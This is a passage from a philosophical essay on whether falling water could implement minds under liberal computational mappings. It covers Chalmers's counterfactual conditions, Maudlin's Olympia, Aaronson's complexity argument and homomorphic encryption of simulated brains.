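| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 1 and 7 | 3 | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 7 and 7 | 7 | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

With the higher threshold, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the system is an AND gate. With the lower threshold, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the system is an OR gate. Neither mapping is contrived, since each uses a single threshold and predicts the output for every input.

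Shagrir argues that we could combine gates of this kind into a machine that implements two complex automata at once, even on Chalmers's strict account of implementation. If each automaton is enough for a mind, the machine has two minds. They could even be two instances of the same program in different states, one seeing a ball as red while the other sees it as blue. In *Can a brain possess two minds?* (2012), Shagrir uses this result against the view that the right computation is enough for a mind. He worries, among other things, that the additional minds would be deluded about the world. For the waterfall argument, the example suggests that a machine can have more than one mind even under restricted mapping. But the machine needs specially designed gates, and Shagrir doesn't claim that every object could do the same.

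In *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, the physicist Stoica (2023) argues that ordinary computers are ambiguous on a much larger scale. He considers programs that keep their input in memory and include a clock, so that no run repeats a state or merges with another. He proves that when such a program has finished working on one input, we can reinterpret its final state as the final state for any other input. If the input has n bits, there are at least (2ⁿ − 2)! ways to reinterpret a given input as another given input. For three bits, the minimum is 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 720.

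Stoica demonstrates this with a program about coins. Two friends have three 5-cent coins, two 10-cent coins and a 25-cent coin, and want to share the money equally. The program checks only the case in which one friend gets everything. Stoica then applies a mathematical transformation to the result and recovers the answer for every other way of sharing the coins, including the fair ones. He concludes that the program carried out all these checks in parallel. But he concedes that the transformation is equivalent to undoing the calculation and redoing it for different shares, so the other answers may come from the transformation.

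Encrypted computing gives another reason to consider unification. Stoica describes fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server process data without decrypting them. Suppose a server runs an encrypted simulation of a mind, and the key is so long that other keys would turn the same data into other minds. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys, while the work of running the simulation grows far more slowly. If every key corresponded to additional experience, a modest amount of computing would create an astronomical amount of experience. Unification avoids this conclusion because the experiences would exist anyway, and the keys would only be ways of finding them. We can also avoid it by denying that every key counts.

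Stoica extends his theorem to brains, since they store memories and don't return to earlier states. Shagrir similarly argues that Putnam's theorem implies his own brain should have "all possible minds". If liberal mapping is true, a human head and an equal volume of water both contain every kind of agony and bliss, which complicates the comparison between waterfalls and humanity.

Blackmon (2016), in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, also argues that a typical human brain hosts many minds. But he assumes that minds depend on the intrinsic physical properties of things like brains, and his argument does not need contrived mappings.

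Stoica uses the number of minds to argue that the human mind isn't a computation. Most of the minds we could find in your brain would hold wildly inconsistent beliefs or contain only noise. If they all existed and you were equally likely to be any of them, your view of the world would almost certainly be less coherent than it is. This argument is a serious problem for anyone who accepts liberal mapping and gives every mapping equal weight. But it doesn't show that the mind isn't a computation, because we could instead conclude that most of the mappings don't count.

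### Whether suffering and bliss cancel

Suppose that all the waterfall's minds are real. We can't show that their total welfare is zero by pairing each mind in agony with one in bliss. We could pair them this way, because for every mapping that yields a mind in agony, there is another that yields a mind in bliss. But if there is no limit to the number of either kind, we could also match each mind in agony with two in bliss, or the other way around, and never run out.

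Even equal numbers of good and bad experiences wouldn't guarantee a balance, because the experiences may differ in intensity. In Tomasik's example, a minute of burning alive has a value of −400. If the most blissful minute were worth +50, a million minutes of each would add up to −350 million. We don't know how the worst possible experiences compare with the best, and Putnam's construction doesn't help us compare them, since it works the same way for every automaton.

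It is also unclear how much a single experience should contribute to the total. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question whether the value of an experience depends on how long it really lasts or how long it seems to last. In a waterfall, these durations could differ greatly, because the mapping determines how many steps of a mind's program occur in a second. One second of falling water could contain either a second or a century of toothache.

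If there are infinitely many minds, their welfare may have no total. Suppose each mind has a welfare of either +1 or −1, and there are infinitely many of both. If we add them alternately, the running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and never settles. If we add two happy minds for each unhappy one, the total rises without limit, and if we add two unhappy minds for each happy one, it falls without limit. All three sums include the same minds and differ only in the order in which we add them.

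The order of the terms can matter even when the values get smaller and smaller. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … adds up to about 0.69. If we take two positive terms before each negative one, the same numbers add up to about 1.04. Bernhard Riemann proved that a series of this kind can be rearranged to give any total. To rule this out, the positive terms and the negative terms must each have a finite sum. Weights could meet this condition if they shrink fast enough as the mappings become more contrived.

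If people were scattered across an infinite universe, we could at least add up their welfare in order of distance from some point. But the minds in a waterfall can't be ordered this way, because any number of them can occupy the same water at the same time. We could list them by the length of their descriptions, but the order would depend partly on the language we used to describe them.

A large number of minds therefore does not by itself determine whether total welfare is positive or negative, or how large it is. If the waterfall's positive and negative welfare were both infinite, their sum would be undefined and could not be compared with humanity's. If only the positive welfare were infinite, the waterfall would outweigh humanity, but it would also outweigh any finite number of people, however good or bad their lives.

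### Averages, suffering and separate claims

So far we have followed premise 5 and tried to find a total. The number of minds would matter less to someone who cares about average welfare, because a hundred billion minds have the same average as 81 if the mix of experiences is the same. But if we included the waterfall's minds in the average, they would vastly outnumber humans and largely determine the result. With infinitely many minds, the average can again depend on the order in which we count them. If we keep adding two minds at +1 for each mind at −1, the average approaches 1/3, and if we do the reverse, it approaches −1/3.

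Suffering-focused views give priority to reducing suffering. On the strictest view, no amount of pleasure makes up for any pain, so the waterfall's value is negative if even one mind in it suffers. On a milder view, a unit of pain might count ten times as much as a unit of pleasure. The total would then be positive only if there were more than ten times as much pleasure as pain, and we have no way of knowing whether there is. Neither view avoids infinite totals, and if a bucket of water contains infinite suffering, a lake contains no more than the bucket does.

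A moral theory that doesn't add up welfare might instead compare people's claims one at a time and favour whoever has the strongest. No number of mild headaches would then outweigh one person's torture, so the number of minds in the waterfall wouldn't matter. But if the water contains every possible mind, it contains one in the worst possible agony, and that mind's claim is at least as strong as any human's. A defender of the theory would have to ask whether anyone could help that mind.

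## Requiring causal structure and counterfactuals

Chalmers makes the most developed case against premise 2 of the waterfall argument, the claim that any mapping is enough for implementation. He accepts that a physical system implements an automaton when its states mirror the automaton's, but he thinks the mirroring must cover what the system would have done in other circumstances as well as what it did.

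### What the water would have done

Under the two-state mapping of the six-moment waterfall, if the water is in state B, it goes next into state A. This could mean only that A came next whenever the water was in B. Or it could mean that the water would go into A however it came to be in B. Chalmers calls the second kind of claim a strong conditional and compares it to a law of nature. If bodies attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual conditions, that would not be a law of gravity.

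According to Chalmers, implementation requires strong conditionals, and Putnam's mapping doesn't provide them. In the second moment the water is in p₂, which counts as B. If a log had come over the edge just then, the water would have gone into some new state r instead of p₃, and r is on neither A's list nor B's. So water in B would not reliably go into A.

Adding r to A's list, along with every other state that a disturbance could produce after p₂, might not repair the mapping, because a different disturbance might produce one of those states after p₁. Since p₁ counts as A, whatever follows it must count as B, and no state can be on both lists.

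The mapping also covers only what the automaton does on this run. Suppose we add three states to the two-state automaton, so that C leads to D, D to E, and E back to C. If the larger automaton starts in A, its run is still ABABAB, and the water still matches it. But nothing in the water corresponds to C. We could pick a physical state that never occurred and call it C, but we would have no reason to expect a D to follow. Chalmers therefore thinks Putnam has matched only one run of the automaton. He requires the mapping to cover every state in the automaton's table, and he requires a system that would make every transition in it.

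Putnam expected an objection about counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had been different. Here the claim is that the water would not have gone into B if it had not been in A. On the philosopher David Lewis's analysis, whether this is true depends on which possible worlds are most similar to ours, and Putnam thought similarity was too vague to be useful. Chalmers replies that his condition covers all, or perhaps most, situations in which the system is in A, however much they differ from the actual one, so it doesn't involve similarity.

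Chalmers doesn't object to the long "or" lists that define A and B, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states and thinks there must be an objective fact about whether something has a mind.

### A clock and a dial

Chalmers concedes that fairly ordinary objects meet these conditions, strict as they sound. He proves that any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no inputs. A clock, in his sense, is a part of the system that reliably goes through a sequence of different states, whatever happens around it. A dial is a part that has many possible settings and stays at whichever one it is on.

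The proof is easy to follow for the automaton with states A to E. We use one setting of the dial for each separate sequence in its table:

| Tick of the clock | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at setting 1 | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at setting 2 | C | D | E | C | D | E |

The system is in state D, for example, when the dial is at 2 and the clock is at tick 2 or 5. If the dial is at 1, the system goes through ABABAB. If the dial had been at 2, the system would have gone through CDECDE, as the automaton's table requires. The transitions are reliable because the clock is reliable. A finite clock's last tick has no successor, so Chalmers assumes a clock with infinitely many states. He thinks most continuous systems probably contain one.

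He also thinks that most physical systems probably contain a clock and a dial. Radioactive decay might serve as the clock, and marks on a rock as the dial. A waterfall and its rocky bed would then implement every automaton without inputs, including the rows of its transition table that a run never uses. So replacing premise 2 with a demand for the right counterfactuals doesn't by itself stop the waterfall argument.

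Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are the wrong kind of machine to be minds. They go through a sequence of states that ends in a cycle, and a wind-up toy or a videotape of someone's life could go through the same sequence as the person. This is consistent with the earlier point that the order of states alone could not distinguish a minute of agony from a minute of bliss.

A similar trick works even when inputs allow a machine's behaviour to branch. If a system records every input, each history of inputs leaves it in a different physical state. We can map each of these states onto the state an automaton would have reached after the same inputs. Chalmers proves that a system with such a record and a dial implements every automaton that produces the same outputs from the same inputs. With these additions, the machine that always outputs zero would implement the prime-checking machine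 after all. The result doesn't apply to a waterfall, because a waterfall doesn't produce the right outputs. But functionalism would again come close to behaviourism, since two people who behaved alike would have the same mind as long as they carried video cameras and dials.

### States with parts

Chalmers's solution is the combinatorial-state automaton, whose states have parts, each with its own set of possible values. A rule determines each part's next value from the current values of the parts and any inputs. A physical system implements the automaton only if each part corresponds to a separate region of the system and the regions would follow the rules starting from any combination of values.

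Suppose an automaton has three parts, each of which is on or off. A part will be on at the next step if exactly one of the other two is on now. We could map the three parts to the top, middle and bottom of the waterfall. Each region passes through six physical states in six moments, and these states can combine in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. Only six of the combinations occurred. But because we interpret each region separately, our mapping also assigns values to the other 210, and the automaton's rules determine what should follow each of them. For example, if the top had been as it was in the first moment, the middle as in the fourth and the bottom as in the second, the water's next states would have had to map to the values the rules require, and we have no reason to think they would have.

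A system could meet these requirements by a trick, but only if each region recorded the states of all the regions, so that we could work out from any one of them what its value should be. With three parts, the records would triple in length at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long after 100 steps. Chalmers calculates that a system with enough parts to be a mind would reach the limits of the universe within a fraction of a second of a brain's life. He is still troubled that such a system would count as an implementation if it could exist. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details open.

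The requirement of separate regions is essential because without it we could take any mapping for an automaton whose states have no parts, and define "the first part is on" as a long list of states of the whole system. Tomasik's gas of five molecules has a separate molecule for each part of its Turing machine, but it fails the other condition because nothing makes the molecules follow the machine's rules if we move one of them.

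A combinatorial-state automaton doesn't need inputs. Chalmers notes that people who are blind, deaf and paralysed clearly have minds. If some of their neurons were in different states, their neurons would still affect one another differently, and this internal structure could be the basis of their experience. He therefore doesn't exclude the waterfall just because it lacks senses.

If Chalmers is right, premise 2 is false. The waterfall then implements no automaton complex enough to be a plausible human mind, so it doesn't contain a vast number of human-like minds. It could still implement some very simple computations, since Chalmers says that every system implements an automaton with one state and most implement one with two. Anyone who thinks that so little computation is enough for a trace of pleasure or pain will still attribute some to the water. But the amount would depend on the water's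 physical structure, so a lake could again contain more pleasure or pain than a bucket of water. One object could also still have several complex minds, like Shagrir's machine of electronic gates.

### Olympia

A toothache at 12:05 seems to depend on what is happening at 12:05, and it is hard to see how branches that the mind never takes could affect it. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, uses this idea to argue against computational theories of consciousness. He assumes that two systems with exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences during it. On this assumption, placing an inert object near a system cannot create or remove an experience if the two never interact.

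His example is an imaginary machine called Olympia, built in four steps:

1. Start with Klara, a machine whose program is supposed to give her a toothache. Her memory is a row of water troughs, each of which stores one bit by being full or empty.
2. Find out which troughs Klara uses during the toothache, and arrange them in the order in which she uses them. If she returns to a trough, put a second trough at the later position and join the two with a pipe.
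3. Build an arm that moves along the row and fills or empties each trough just as Klara would have done.
4. Attach a float to each trough and connect it by a chain to a copy of Klara. A block of wood jams the copy's gears in the state that Klara would have reached at that step. If the water level is not what it should be, the float moves and pulls out the block, and the copy takes over from the arm.

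The arm does the same thing whatever is in the troughs. It processes no information, so Maudlin thinks a computational functionalist must deny that the arm has a toothache. Olympia, the complete machine, responds correctly to every possible arrangement of full and empty troughs, so it is running Klara's program and should have the toothache. But when the troughs start out as expected, no float moves and every copy of Klara stands still, so the arm produces all the activity, exactly as it did before the copies were added.

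Maudlin then imagines hanging a thin piece of metal between the idle gears of each copy, without touching them. If a float now pulled out a block, the gears would jam against the metal, so Olympia no longer has the right counterfactuals. He also imagines the chains slowly rusting until they would break if anything pulled them. On the computational theory, the toothache would suddenly stop at that point, even though nothing in the machine had moved differently.

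Maudlin uses a pinball table to argue that systems with different counterfactuals can have the same physical activity. If we remove some pins that the ball never touches, the ball follows the same path for the same reasons, even though removing them changes the path it would have taken after a different starting push. He extends the point to brains. Suppose that researchers record every neuron in a person's brain twice and find identical patterns of firing, but between the recordings someone cut a connection among neurons that were silent both times. The computational theory would allow the person to be conscious during the first recording and unconscious during the second.

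Maudlin concludes that running a program is not enough for any kind of mind, though it may be necessary. He says that, for all he knows, suitably connected troughs and hoses could feel pain, so his argument doesn't rely on the strangeness of minds made of water. He doesn't think that waterfalls have toothaches under Putnam's mapping, but his argument creates a problem for anyone who accepts premise 1, because dropping the requirement about unused branches removes one of the main reasons for rejecting that mapping.

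### Deleting the unused branches

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, reaches a similar result by changing a machine gradually. He adapts Chalmers's argument about replacing someone's neurons with chips one at a time and asking when their experience would fade. Bishop's robot runs a program that meets Chalmers's conditions. It looks at a red square and keeps reporting its colour, with the same input throughout. Bishop deletes the branches that the program doesn't take, one by one, until only a single sequence of steps remains. If the unused branches mattered, the experience of red would have to change somewhere along the way. But each robot in the series differs from the one before only in lacking some steps that neither carries out.

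Tomasik applies a version of the argument to ordinary software by removing a program's unused branches. Suppose a program includes the instruction "if the light is red, stop; otherwise, go". When the light is red, deleting "otherwise, go" does not change what the computer does.

Chalmers objected that Bishop's final robot is insensitive to its input, like a clockwork toy. Bishop replies by imagining that the first robot's camera breaks and its image store is stuck on a red square. The robot would then report red whatever was in front of it. But the same program would be receiving the same numbers as when it saw a real red square, so Bishop thinks its experience would also be the same, like a human hallucination of red.

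This reply doesn't fully answer Chalmers. The broken camera makes the robot insensitive to the world, but the program is still sensitive to the stored image and would have reported green if the image had been green. Chalmers treats the people without working senses in the same way, counting the signals that reach the visual cortex, rather than the light that reaches the eyes, as the input. Bishop's deletions also remove the program's sensitivity to the stored image.

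Bishop's final robot also differs from a waterfall in how its steps come about. In the robot, the program and the contents of the memory bring about the next step. Under Putnam's mapping, the water only has to pass through different states, which we then label. Someone could think this difference matters while agreeing that the deleted branches don't, just as we can ignore the pins on the pinball table that the ball never touches without ignoring the ones it hits.

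Maudlin's own view is similar. He discusses a story by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff in which someone separates a brain's neurons and scatters them across the universe, while devices make each neuron fire at the right time. Maudlin says the neurons no longer have functional roles, because they no longer cause one another to fire. The same reasoning would exclude the six-moment waterfall, since its states form the steps of a mind only because we label them that way.

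### Whether welfare could depend on idle parts

If Olympia's toothache depends on her idle machinery, we could end it by sliding some metal between gears that aren't moving. The pain would be gone even though the arm would still travel along the same troughs and move the same water. But if a surgeon cut some connections that a human patient wasn't using, and the same neurons kept firing and the patient kept complaining, we would not believe that the pain had stopped.

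If the quantity of experience depends on reliability, as Bostrom suggests, the pain would not end suddenly as the chains rusted. It might decline gradually instead, but the cause would still be rust on chains that nothing pulls.

Defenders of computational theories have several replies to Maudlin. *Conscious Computations* argues that he confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computations. An algorithm includes instructions for inputs that never arrive, while a computation is a change from one particular input to an output. If experiences belong to computations, the idle copies of Klara may be irrelevant. But this distinction doesn't by itself explain why the waterfall isn't carrying out a computation.

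Another reply is to treat implementation as a matter of dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. Computing would consist of changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it. A machine could then run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on others, and it wouldn't need spare machinery. This would make Olympia's copies unnecessary, though it might also mean that the arm alone has the toothache. The reply excludes the waterfall if the water's changes don't come from the right dispositions, and a mapping written down afterwards gives us no reason to think they do.

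Chalmers's suggestion of a uniform mechanism could be used to deny that Olympia runs the program. The arm produces the transitions when the troughs are as expected, and the gears of a copy produce them in every other case. Perhaps no machine with a mechanism divided in this way implements Klara's program. But this reply doesn't help with the cut connection in a human brain, where nobody has replaced the mechanism with an arm.

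Mallah (2014), in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, defends counterfactual conditions by attacking the gradual arguments against them. In his partial-brain case, we remove part of a brain and give the rest exactly the signals it would have received. The remaining neurons behave just as before, but there is presumably less experience. If so, experience can shrink without any of the remaining parts behaving differently, which weakens the inference from unchanged activity in the rest of the robot to unchanged experience. But the removed part of the brain had been active, whereas Bishop deletes only branches that did nothing.

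Even with these replies, it is odd that a pain could depend on motionless gears. The objection is strongest against requiring a system to have every program branch it will never use. It doesn't apply to requiring that the active parts cause one another's changes, which may be enough to rule out the minds a waterfall would have under Putnam's mapping.

### Mechanisms and a system's own states

Other accounts restrict where the states in a mapping can come from. On the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to process certain states according to rules, whatever the states are made of. We identify its parts by what they do in the mechanism. We can choose whether to call a voltage 0 or 1, but the circuit determines which voltages belong together, because it responds to some of them in the same way. In the six-moment waterfall,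 nothing responds to p₁, p₃ and p₅ in the same way, so they belong together only because we put them on the same list.

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) draw on Piccinini's work to propose two criteria that a computation must meet to be relevant to consciousness, though they don't regard meeting both as sufficient for consciousness. First, the computation must be a fact about the system that doesn't depend on anyone's labels. If we rename the system's variables without changing how they affect one another, the computation must stay the same, as a triangle keeps its angles when we swap the axes of a graph.

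Their second criterion requires that a system's variables constrain one another and that the system respond to interventions in a way that reflects this organisation. An intervention changes one variable and lets the system continue from there. A bimetallic strip, which bends when it gets warmer, responds reliably but fails because it has only one relevant variable. A lookup table that reproduces a mind's answers fails because its entries don't constrain one another. A recording of a mind's activity fails because changing one moment of it doesn't lead to the changes that would have followed in the original.

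Ma and Kanai accept that labels are arbitrary. In an example they take from Lerchner, another critic of computational theories, the same series of voltages could stand for Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or stock-market prices. They argue that choosing a system's variables is different because the choice can be wrong. It is wrong if it implies that changing one variable will affect another and the effect doesn't occur.

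This distinction matters for the waterfall because the agony and bliss mappings group the water's physical states differently, as well as labeling them differently. The first criterion alone therefore doesn't exclude them. They fail because they make no correct predictions about interventions, which is close to Chalmers's complaint about the log.

The two criteria also allow for a waterfall to compute something. The pressure and speed of the water in one place affect the pressure and speed in another, and a rock dropped into the stream would change the flow in characteristic ways. This structure probably meets both criteria, but there is no reason to expect it to match the structure of a mind.

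Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, distinguish implementing a computation from intrinsically realising it. For implementation, they require a mapping that works across the relevant inputs and disturbances, which rules out a mapping read off a single run. For intrinsic realisation, they also require that each group of physical states make a difference to how the system behaves. A clock and a dial probably fail this test, because the mapping groups ticks 1, 3 and 5 together but nothing in the system responds to whether a tick is odd or even.

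In earlier work, Kanai and Ma had defined a system's states by their effects on its outputs. Let δ*(x, w) be the state that the system reaches if it starts in x and receives the series of inputs w, and let o be the output of a state. Two states x and y count as the same if

o(δ*(x, w)) = o(δ*(y, w)) for every w.

This removes the freedom to choose a mapping, because the system's behaviour determines which states are the same. But it also makes a lookup table equivalent to any mind with the same outputs, much as Chalmers's input memory did. Kanai and Ma now add interventions on the system's internal parts and measurements of what those parts do. Which of these are relevant depends partly on one's theory of consciousness.

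Sutter and colleagues' theorem about neural networks suggests that the additional condition on states is needed, since interventions alone did not prevent triviality there. But Ma and Kanai admit that different ways of choosing the level of detail at which a system's own organisation appears can give different answers for the same system. Both of their papers rely on responses to interventions that may never occur, so Maudlin's question about idle parts applies to them too.

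### Conditions that ordinary computers might fail

A condition that excluded waterfalls only by excluding every computer would give a functionalist little comfort. The main conditions treat the examples differently:

| Condition | Waterfall, six-moment mapping | Clock and dial | Ordinary computer running a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions are reliable | Fails | Passes | Passes while it works normally |
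| Unused rows would also work | Fails | Passes | Passes within its limits |
| Parts of a complex state have separate regions | Fails | Fails | May fail if data move around |
| Groups of states make a real difference | Fails | Probably fails | Probably passes |

The reliability condition has to allow for some disruptions, since a hammer blow stops a computer from following its program and a stroke can do the same to a brain. Chalmers suggests that the condition might exclude extraordinary circumstances, which leaves some vagueness about how reliable a machine must be. The waterfall still fails the condition, because ordinary changes in its surroundings are enough to break Putnam's mapping.

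The requirement of separate regions is a bigger problem for computers. With virtual memory, a computer stores data wherever it has free space and tracks where the data is. One part of a program's state may therefore be in different places at different times, and two parts may use the same place. Chalmers acknowledges that his condition may be too strict here, and suggests saying that the computer implements a more complicated automaton, which includes the record of locations and is mathematically related to the original one. Mallah instead proposes information-based criteria for deciding when the parts are independent. Any such solution must let data move without letting each part be an arbitrary list of states of the whole system.

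Some theories set conditions that ordinary computers clearly do not meet. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a physical system's causal powers over itself. Kanai and Ma report an argument by Findlay and colleagues (2024) that, on this theory, a computer could simulate another system perfectly without having that system's experiences. Someone who accepts this gives up premise 1, and so no longer needs to restrict mappings to avoid concluding that a waterfall suffers because it computes a human mind.

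## Asking whether the interpretation does the computing

Another way to reject premise 2 is to examine the mapping. A mapping from falling water to a mind may have to do all the computing itself, in which case the water contributes nothing. The best-known version of this reply comes from computational complexity theory, which studies the time and memory needed to solve problems.

### A waterfall that plays chess

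Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, considers what playing chess with the help of Niagara Falls would require. We would have to translate the chess position into a starting state of the water, let the water fall, and translate its final state into a move.

Liberal mapping seems to make this easy. Suppose the water could start in any of n states, s₁ to sₙ, and the laws of physics take each sᵢ to a different final state, tᵢ. We want the water to follow a rule that turns each number i from 1 to n into a number σ(i), with a different result for each i. We label the starting state sᵢ with i and the final state tᵢ with σ(i). If the rule turns 1 into 2, 2 into 3 and 3 into 1, we label the three final states 2, 3 and 1. The numbers can stand for anything, so we could label each starting state with a chess position and the matching final state with the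 same position and a good move.

Putnam's mapping covers a single run, but this one covers every starting state on the list. It gives the right move even for positions that never come up, so we can't reject it just because the game might have gone differently. But nobody could write the labels without already knowing the good moves.

In computer science, a reduction translates one problem into another. A useful reduction leaves the hard part to the device that solves the second problem. Suppose a machine can only square numbers, and we want to multiply 7 by 5. We add the numbers to get 12, subtract them to get 2, and have the machine square both results, which gives 144 and 4. The difference is 140, and a quarter of that is 35. This works for any two numbers because (a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab. We only had to add, subtract and divide by 4, so the machine did the hard part of the multiplication.

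Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that can consult a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that uses similar amounts of time and memory. He has no proof, and he says we can't be sure without detailed knowledge of the physics of waterfalls. But the conjecture is very plausible, because nothing in the flow of water depends on the rules of chess. If good moves come out, the knowledge of chess must have come from the translation. A program might use the water as a source of random numbers, but computers have other sources that would almost certainly work as well.

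The conjecture assumes that we describe the water's states in a reasonable way. A critic could say that this begs the question, since we could choose a description of each final state that includes the right chess move. Aaronson replies that every computational problem depends on some way of writing down the question and the answer. If we always wrote whole numbers as products of primes, with 3 × 5 for 15, finding their prime factors would be trivial, but we wouldn't have discovered a fast method of factoring.

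Complexity theorists face a similar difficulty when they try to identify the hardest problems that computers can solve efficiently. A problem qualifies if all the others can be translated into it. But if the translator can be any efficient program, every one of these problems qualifies, because the translator can solve the original problem itself. The theorists therefore restrict the translator, often by letting its working memory grow only with the logarithm of the input's length. Aaronson concludes that a chess program and a waterfall are equivalent in an interesting sense only if we can translate between them by a method too weak to solve either problem on its own.

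Aaronson's test differs from the counterfactual reply, which concerns what the physical system would have done. Chalmers's system of a clock and a dial has the right counterfactuals for every automaton without inputs. But to learn which state the automaton is in at tick 5, we need a table that someone has filled in by working through the automaton's steps. The system fails the test because the clock only indicates which entry to read.

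A recording raises the opposite problem. A printout of every state of a simulated mind is simple to translate into that mind's states, but the printout computes nothing. Aaronson can exclude recordings because he requires the device to help with any chess position, and a record of one game doesn't help with another. If we apply the same requirement to minds, however, we again have to explain how a toothache could depend on situations that never arise. The reply therefore works best when combined with the requirement that a system's active parts cause one another's changes.

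### From chess to pain

Aaronson was answering the claim that computations are "about" something only in relation to an observer. His conjecture gives a sense in which a waterfall has nothing to do with chess, whoever is looking at it. Determining which things feel pain is a further step, and he does not argue that his conjecture settles it.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) measures a system's intelligence by dividing the logarithm of the number of independent outputs it can produce by the length of its description. Changing the slope of a river from 30 to 31 degrees makes almost no difference to what the water does, so the river has about one independent output. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so by this measure the river's intelligence is close to zero. Choi says explicitly that consciousness is a separate question. Pain, unlike a chess move, isn't something anyone asks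 a system for, and an animal that could do nothing clever might still suffer.

Moravec could therefore accept Aaronson's conjecture that a waterfall is no help in playing chess, and still hold that the waterfall contains people who feel pain. In his view, a simulated world exists in its own right, so its inhabitants don't need an outsider to interpret it, any more than we need someone outside our universe to interpret ours.

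Aaronson's side can answer that usefulness is evidence of where the structure of a computation lies. If we can take away the water and lose nothing, the structure wasn't in the water. Moravec more or less agrees, since he says we could read the book without the clock. They still disagree about whether a mind exists when no physical thing has its structure. If it does, as Moravec thinks, it would exist without any waterfall, so it is odd to count its welfare as the waterfall's.

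### The same test for a brain

In a comment on steven0461's post *Taking Occam Seriously* (2009), SilasBarta argued that the interpreter needed to find WordStar in Searle's wall would be so complex that "it is itself the algorithm", and the motion of the molecules is only background noise. The interpretation would also have to keep growing as the program ran, whereas a personal computer's screen and keyboard do the same job however long the program runs.

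Paul Almond, whose essay had started the exchange, replied that one could apply the same test to a brain. To discover that a brain is running a particular mind, someone would have to run a procedure on it, and that procedure would do some of the computing. He asked whether this would mean the person was "not all there". He also pointed out that if we care only about ten seconds of a computation, one fixed interpretation is enough, though it may be complicated.

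SilasBarta is right that the two interpretations differ, because a method of reading a brain would still work tomorrow and a list of the wall's past states would not. Almond's point about ten seconds is harder to answer, because complexity theorists usually study how the time and memory a problem needs grow with its size, and ten seconds of one mind is a problem of one size. Over those ten seconds, both interpretations are finite and differ only in degree. Almond accepts this and gives less statistical weight to minds that are harder to find, partly because of a case in which a mind slowly encrypts itself.

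The dispute resumed under David Manheim's post *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* (2024). Manheim compares the rock to a list of whole numbers. We can match step 1 of any program with 1, step 2 with 2, and so on, but nobody thinks the numbers run the program. Someone must run the program elsewhere to write down what each number stands for.

A commenter objected that the finished mapping is inert, so if anything is happening, it is happening in the popcorn (the commenters' substitute for the rock). Manheim answered that the computing happened earlier, when someone made the mapping. A nerve signal takes a few milliseconds to reach his fingers, he wrote, but that doesn't mean his fingers do the thinking. The critics then raised Almond's point in another form. If the popcorn needs a map, they argued, a brain should need one too, yet a brain is conscious before anyone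 has mapped it.

Premise 2 requires only that a mapping exist mathematically, which it does whether or not anyone has worked it out, so Manheim's argument doesn't directly refute liberal mapping. But the argument does remove much of liberal mapping's appeal, because we can now say where the computing happens in each case. Working out a mapping from a waterfall to a person in agony requires a computer somewhere to simulate the agony, and a functionalist should worry about that computer. If nobody works out the mapping, no computing of this kind takes place. In a brain, the computing happens without anyone working out a mapping, because the neurons themselves bring about the next step.

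Manheim also claims that mapping every program onto the whole numbers would mean solving the halting problem, the provably unsolvable problem of telling whether any given program will ever stop. The argument doesn't need this claim, and a defender of the waterfall can avoid it by considering only one minute of a mind's activity.

### Computing with data that nobody can read

Even if the interpreter does the computing in a waterfall, a mind can be very hard to find and still be present. Modern cryptography provides an example.

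A toy version shows how fully homomorphic encryption, the technique behind Stoica's encrypted server, lets a computer process data it cannot read. We encrypt numbers by multiplying them by a secret key, say 9, so that 3 becomes 27 and 4 becomes 36. Someone who doesn't know the key adds these and returns 63. We divide by 9 and get 7, which is 3 + 4. They can also multiply 27 by 36 to get 972, which we divide by 81 to get 12. This scheme would be easy to break, since 27 and 36 are both multiples of 9, and real schemes are far more complicated. *Secure numerical simulations using fully homomorphic encryption* (2024) describes the property that all of them share. If x is the data, f the calculation and F the version of f for encrypted data, then

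decrypt(F(encrypt(x))) = f(x).

Some homomorphic encryption schemes allow only addition or only multiplication, and others allow both for a limited number of steps. A fully homomorphic scheme allows both for any number of steps. Craig Gentry announced the first one in 2009.

The mailing-list message *Fully Homomorphic Encryption* describes running a brain simulation on encrypted data. You convert the simulation into additions and multiplications, replace each with its encrypted version, and give someone an encrypted file of your brain's state. They run it for a simulated year and send back a file they can't read, which you decrypt to get the state your brain would have reached. This is only a thought experiment for now. Kun's *Frequently asked questions about FHE* gives face recognition in a few seconds on one powerful graphics processor as an example of what was possible in 2025.

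Suppose the simulated person is in severe pain. Without the key, the machine seems to shuffle random digits. In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson credits his former student Andy Drucker with a version in which the only copy of the key is in another galaxy. He asks whether the machine would still be producing someone's consciousness.

There are three important differences between this machine and the waterfall:

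- The key is short, and it stays the same length whether the simulation lasts a minute or a year. The waterfall's mapping needs a new entry for every moment.
- The key contains no information about the person. Its owner could have chosen it before deciding what to simulate, and could use it equally well for a weather forecast.
- Decrypting the result takes far less work than running the simulation. The owner of the key really does get help from the machine, as we did from the machine that squares numbers.

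The encrypted person is therefore hard to find but doesn't come from the interpreter, whereas any mind found in the waterfall has to come entirely from the mapping.

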